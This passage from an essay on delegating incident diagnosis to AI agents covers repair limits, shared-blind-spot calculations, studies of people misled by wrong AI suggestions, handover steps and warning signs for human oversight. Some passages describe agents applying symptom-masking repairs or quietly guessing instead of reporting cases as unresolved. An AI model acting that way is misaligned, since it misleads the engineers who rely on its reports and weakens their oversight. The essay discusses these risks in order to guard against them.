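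The personal blog post *let the agent answer the page first* (tianpan.co, 2026) recommends that agents make repairs without approval only from a short list of reviewed actions, with hard limits such as changing no more than one machine at a time. If the measurement doesn't recover after a repair, the software pages a person. Given Hochstein's scenario, the agent should also undo its first failed repair and stop. Ghosh and colleagues warn that agents can overload monitoring services built for people's slower pace, so even an agent that only reads data needs limits.

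Agents are most useful when delay does a lot of harm. Before the video company Kuaishou introduced its diagnostic agent, engineers took about 52 minutes on average to locate a root cause, according to *KRCA* (2026). Diviner produces its first useful hypothesis in a median of 7 minutes. Meta's incidents took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation when Diviner assisted, though these incidents may have differed from the others in other ways. When delay does little harm, a company gains little by letting an agent act alone. The invented company's weekly model can wait until morning because last week's model still works.

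It is easy to forget, until an outage happens, that a model can't diagnose an outage that has taken it down. Amazon's Kiro agent runs on the same command-line tool that customers use, and that tool's requests travel through the serving path that the agent investigates, as Somarouthu describes. The agent could diagnose stalled answers from one model, but a failure of the whole path would presumably stop the agent too. Using models from several developers doesn't remove this dependence if requests to all of them go through the same path.

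When an agent depends only partly on the failed system, the dependence is harder to notice because the agent keeps working. When the Claude Code bug cleared the agent's earlier reasoning at every turn, anyone who used that version to investigate would have been relying on an agent with the same fault. If the monitoring system fails, an agent's search for errors may return nothing, and the agent may conclude that there were none. The remedy is a second agent on separate infrastructure, with its own access to copies of the logs, and people who can start investigating without either agent.

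The answers can be quite different for different failures, as these invented cases show:

| Failure | Can someone test the cause? | Can someone undo the action? | Cost of delay | Does the agent depend on it? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 50 web servers stops responding | Yes | Yes, a restart loses nothing | Moderate | No | The agent restarts it, once |
| The weekly model loses accuracy | Yes, by retraining | Yes, the old model still exists | Low | No | The agent diagnoses, and a person approves the repair |
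| A program overwrites customer records | Yes, on a copy | No | High | No | A person pauses the program and decides, using the agent's evidence |
| The AI provider has an outage | Not with this agent | Depends on the repair | High | Yes | People take over, or an agent that runs elsewhere |

### What reaches people out of 100 failures

Suppose an agent diagnoses 100 failures and gets 78 right. A check, such as removing the suspected cause, passes 95% of the right diagnoses and 20% of the wrong ones, as in the earlier illustration. The company accepts the diagnoses that pass and sends the rest to people. If the check tends to miss the same errors as the agent, it might pass 60% of the wrong diagnoses instead of 20%.

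| | Check passes 20% of wrong diagnoses | Check passes 60% of wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses accepted | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 4.4 | 13.2 |
| Share of accepted diagnoses that are wrong | 5.6% | 15.1% |
| Cases sent to people | 21.5 | 12.7 |

With the shared blind spots, the company accepts three times as many wrong diagnoses, yet its engineers handle 41% fewer cases. A manager who saw only how often engineers were paged would think the agent had improved.

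The share of accepted diagnoses that are wrong also depends on the agent's own success rate. If the agent got only 45 of the 100 right, which is Diviner's rate for exact causes, and never abstained, the first check would accept about 54 diagnoses, and about 20% of those would be wrong. Kuaishou reports that its agent found the right service and type of failure in 82% of 483 emergencies, but that is easier than finding an exact cause. A company should therefore use its own agent's success rate for each class of failure.

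The agent's diagnosis is also unusually likely to be wrong in the cases that reach people. With the first check, it is wrong in 17.6 of those 21.5 cases, or 82%, so an engineer who takes over will usually be reading a plausible but wrong explanation.

### How people respond to a wrong diagnosis

Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024), in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, measured how wrong repairs affect developers. They gave 40 computer science students four bugs each from real Java programs, and about 30 minutes for each bug. The students got a suggested repair for some bugs and no help for others. Some of the suggestions were deceptive, meaning they passed all the available tests without properly fixing the bug. The students knew that a suggestion might not help and that passing the tests didn't prove a bug was fixed.

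| Suggestion | Correct repair | Passed the tests but wrong | Failed a test | No repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Deceptive | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct, from a repair tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without a suggestion, students submitted 10 wrong repairs in 40 attempts and often submitted nothing. With a deceptive suggestion, they submitted 29 wrong repairs. The fall in correct repairs from 15 to 8 could be chance, but the rise in repairs that passed the tests but were wrong is far too large to be. Students rated the deceptive suggestions lower than the correct ones, but most still submitted a repair with the same kind of flaw. More experienced students were no better at recognising the problem.

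These suggestions came from older repair tools and had no written explanation. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) tested programmers with and without a language model, GPT-4o mini. On most measures, those without the model did as well or better. Plausible but wrong suggestions sent people in fruitless directions. Novices were most at risk, while experts could often tell that something was wrong. The study was small. The model is also very old now, so its advice was probably worse than a current agent's.

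*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 111 medical students received correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, and the correct ones didn't significantly improve accuracy. The students' confidence didn't reliably show which of their answers were right.

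People's opinion of an explanation is also a poor guide to its usefulness. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), programmers preferred error messages that a language model had rewritten, but the new messages didn't reliably help them fix more bugs or fix them faster.

A wrong diagnosis can still be useful if it identifies the right category of fault. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 people and four bugs in transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models. Each participant chose a repair for two bugs with a report from a diagnostic tool and for two without one. For three of the bugs, the report named the right category but the wrong root cause. On those three, participants chose the right repair in 16 of 30 attempts without the report and in 26 of 33 with it. The tool was not a language model, and choosing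 between repairs is easier than writing one.

The results may differ from those of the Java experiment because the students received a finished repair that they could submit unchanged, while the people with the transformer bugs received a part of the system to look at and still had to decide what to do. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) reports that engineers at Westermo, which makes industrial network equipment, similarly valued the log evidence that an agent found even when they rejected the root cause it proposed.

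This is a reason to doubt Tane's view that an investigation should always end in a code change. A finished repair saves a lot of time when the diagnosis is right, but when it is wrong, people may approve the repair because it's there. An engineer could look at the evidence and form an opinion before opening the proposed change. None of these studies directly compared that order with seeing the change first.

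Letting the AI system withhold weak answers also seems to reduce how often its mistakes mislead people. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians on cases where an AI system was inaccurate. They were right 63% of the time without it, 53% when they saw its output and 62% when it could withhold its answer. However, clinicians missed more of the conditions that were present when the system withheld its answer.

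### What a person needs in order to judge a diagnosis

A person can evaluate a diagnosis without being able to produce it, as a judge can weigh a forensic report without doing the lab work. The person needs to know what the system is supposed to do, what evidence would count against the diagnosis, and how to request a test that could confirm it or rule it out.

People must first know how the system is meant to behave. In the DevOps Paradox podcast episode *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), Darin Pope gives the example of a program that crashes because a value is missing. An agent may add a line that skips missing values without asking why the value was missing. Suppose the value is the customer's name on an order. Someone who knows that every order must have a customer can reject this repair without reading any code, because it would let orders without customers pass unnoticed.

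That knowledge is at risk in companies where agents write nearly all the code. The guest on the same episode, Nawaz Dhandala of OneUptime, would let an agent respond to the first alert but has a person approve repairs to the live service. His 22 engineers ship half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it. They do review the architecture and changes to how the company stores its data. That may be enough to judge some diagnoses, but it won't be if the fault is in a detail that nobody has written down.

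Second, the person must know what would count against the diagnosis, such as a failure that continues after someone undoes the suspected change. If the agent reports that it found no errors, the person should ask whether the search ran successfully, on the right machines and for the right period. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a timed-out search is no evidence that errors were absent. A useful brief makes such mistakes easy to see. In experiments with mazes, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that people followed wrong AI advice less often when the explanation highlighted where the proposed path crossed a wall.

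To order a decisive test, the person must ask for a result that the diagnosis and its best alternative predict differently. The invented company's manager could say, "If the loader is at fault, show me ten messages from the large file with the labels they got." Anyone who can read the messages can see whether the labels fit. The manager should also look at ten from a small file for comparison. The manager also needs the authority to use computing time on the test and to delay the repair until the result is in.

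The company still needs people who can diagnose from scratch when the agent is down or has no answer. Bainbridge warned that this skill fades without practice, and there is now some evidence that AI help can stop people from acquiring it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The largest gap was on debugging questions. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

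The developers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them, which may be why they learned more about debugging. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four participants who repeatedly asked it to find or check their bugs averaged 24% on the quiz, while seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the better learners may have preferred to ask about concepts. The experiment lasted about an hour and tested people who were learning something new, so it doesn't show that experienced engineers lose skills they already have.

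A company that wants its people to stay skilled at diagnosis can have them diagnose some failures before they see the agent's answer. Some of these should be easy, because the agent mostly passes on hard cases, and people learn little from failures they can't solve.

### Handing a case from the agent to a person

A good handover leaves the system in a known state and gives the person a decision to make. It could go as follows:

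1. The agent stops making changes, and the software that runs it withdraws its permission to make more. The agent lists each change it made, when it made it and whether it has undone it. This prevents the situation Hochstein fears, where people and agents work against each other.
2. The system pages a person and keeps paging until someone accepts the case. tianpan.co's *The On-Call Runbook That Assumed a Human Would Read the Page* (2026) recommends separate signals for "received" and "owned". An agent may send the first, but only the second should stop the system from calling the next person.
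3. The agent posts a short brief. The one that *ARGUS* (2026) shows contains the proposed cause with a confidence label, the evidence with its sources, numbered repairs and a record of which data the agent covered. The brief should also name the rival causes, with the result that ruled out each one, and any that remain. The confidence label should state which tests the diagnosis has passed. Westermo's engineers found detailed reasoning and internal tool information unnecessary or confusing, so those belong in a separate log.
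4. The person checks the current state of the system directly, then writes one sentence on what it should be doing. This takes a minute and may show that the agent was working on the wrong symptom.
5. The person chooses the next test or a reversible repair. The agent can still collect evidence, but it changes the system only on instruction.
6. When the case is over, the person records the confirmed cause, or marks it as unknown. The case then joins the set of past failures that the company uses to test its agents.

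### Signs that delegation is failing

The company can't judge whether delegation is working by the number of pages, because that number also falls when the check lets more wrong diagnoses through. It needs to recheck some of the diagnoses it accepted. Suppose people pick 20 at random each month and investigate them without looking at the agent's answer. If 5.6% of accepted diagnoses are wrong, they have a 32% chance of finding no wrong ones in the sample. If 15.1% are wrong, the chance is only 4%. Finding none in one month is therefore mildly reassuring, and finding several is a reason to tighten the check.

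Failures that return after a repair are another warning, especially if the agent gives a different cause each time. A growing number of repairs that skip bad values, restart programs or raise alarm thresholds is also a warning, because such repairs typically treat only the symptom. If the agent stops reporting cases as unresolved while new kinds of failure keep appearing, it has probably started to guess.

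Another sign is that engineers approve nearly every diagnosis within a minute or two and can't say what result would have changed their minds. They may also take longer and longer to run a first useful test after a handover. The simplest check is to switch the agent off for an afternoon and give the team an old failure to diagnose. If they can't get started without the agent, they should take back some of the routine cases before the company delegates anything more.
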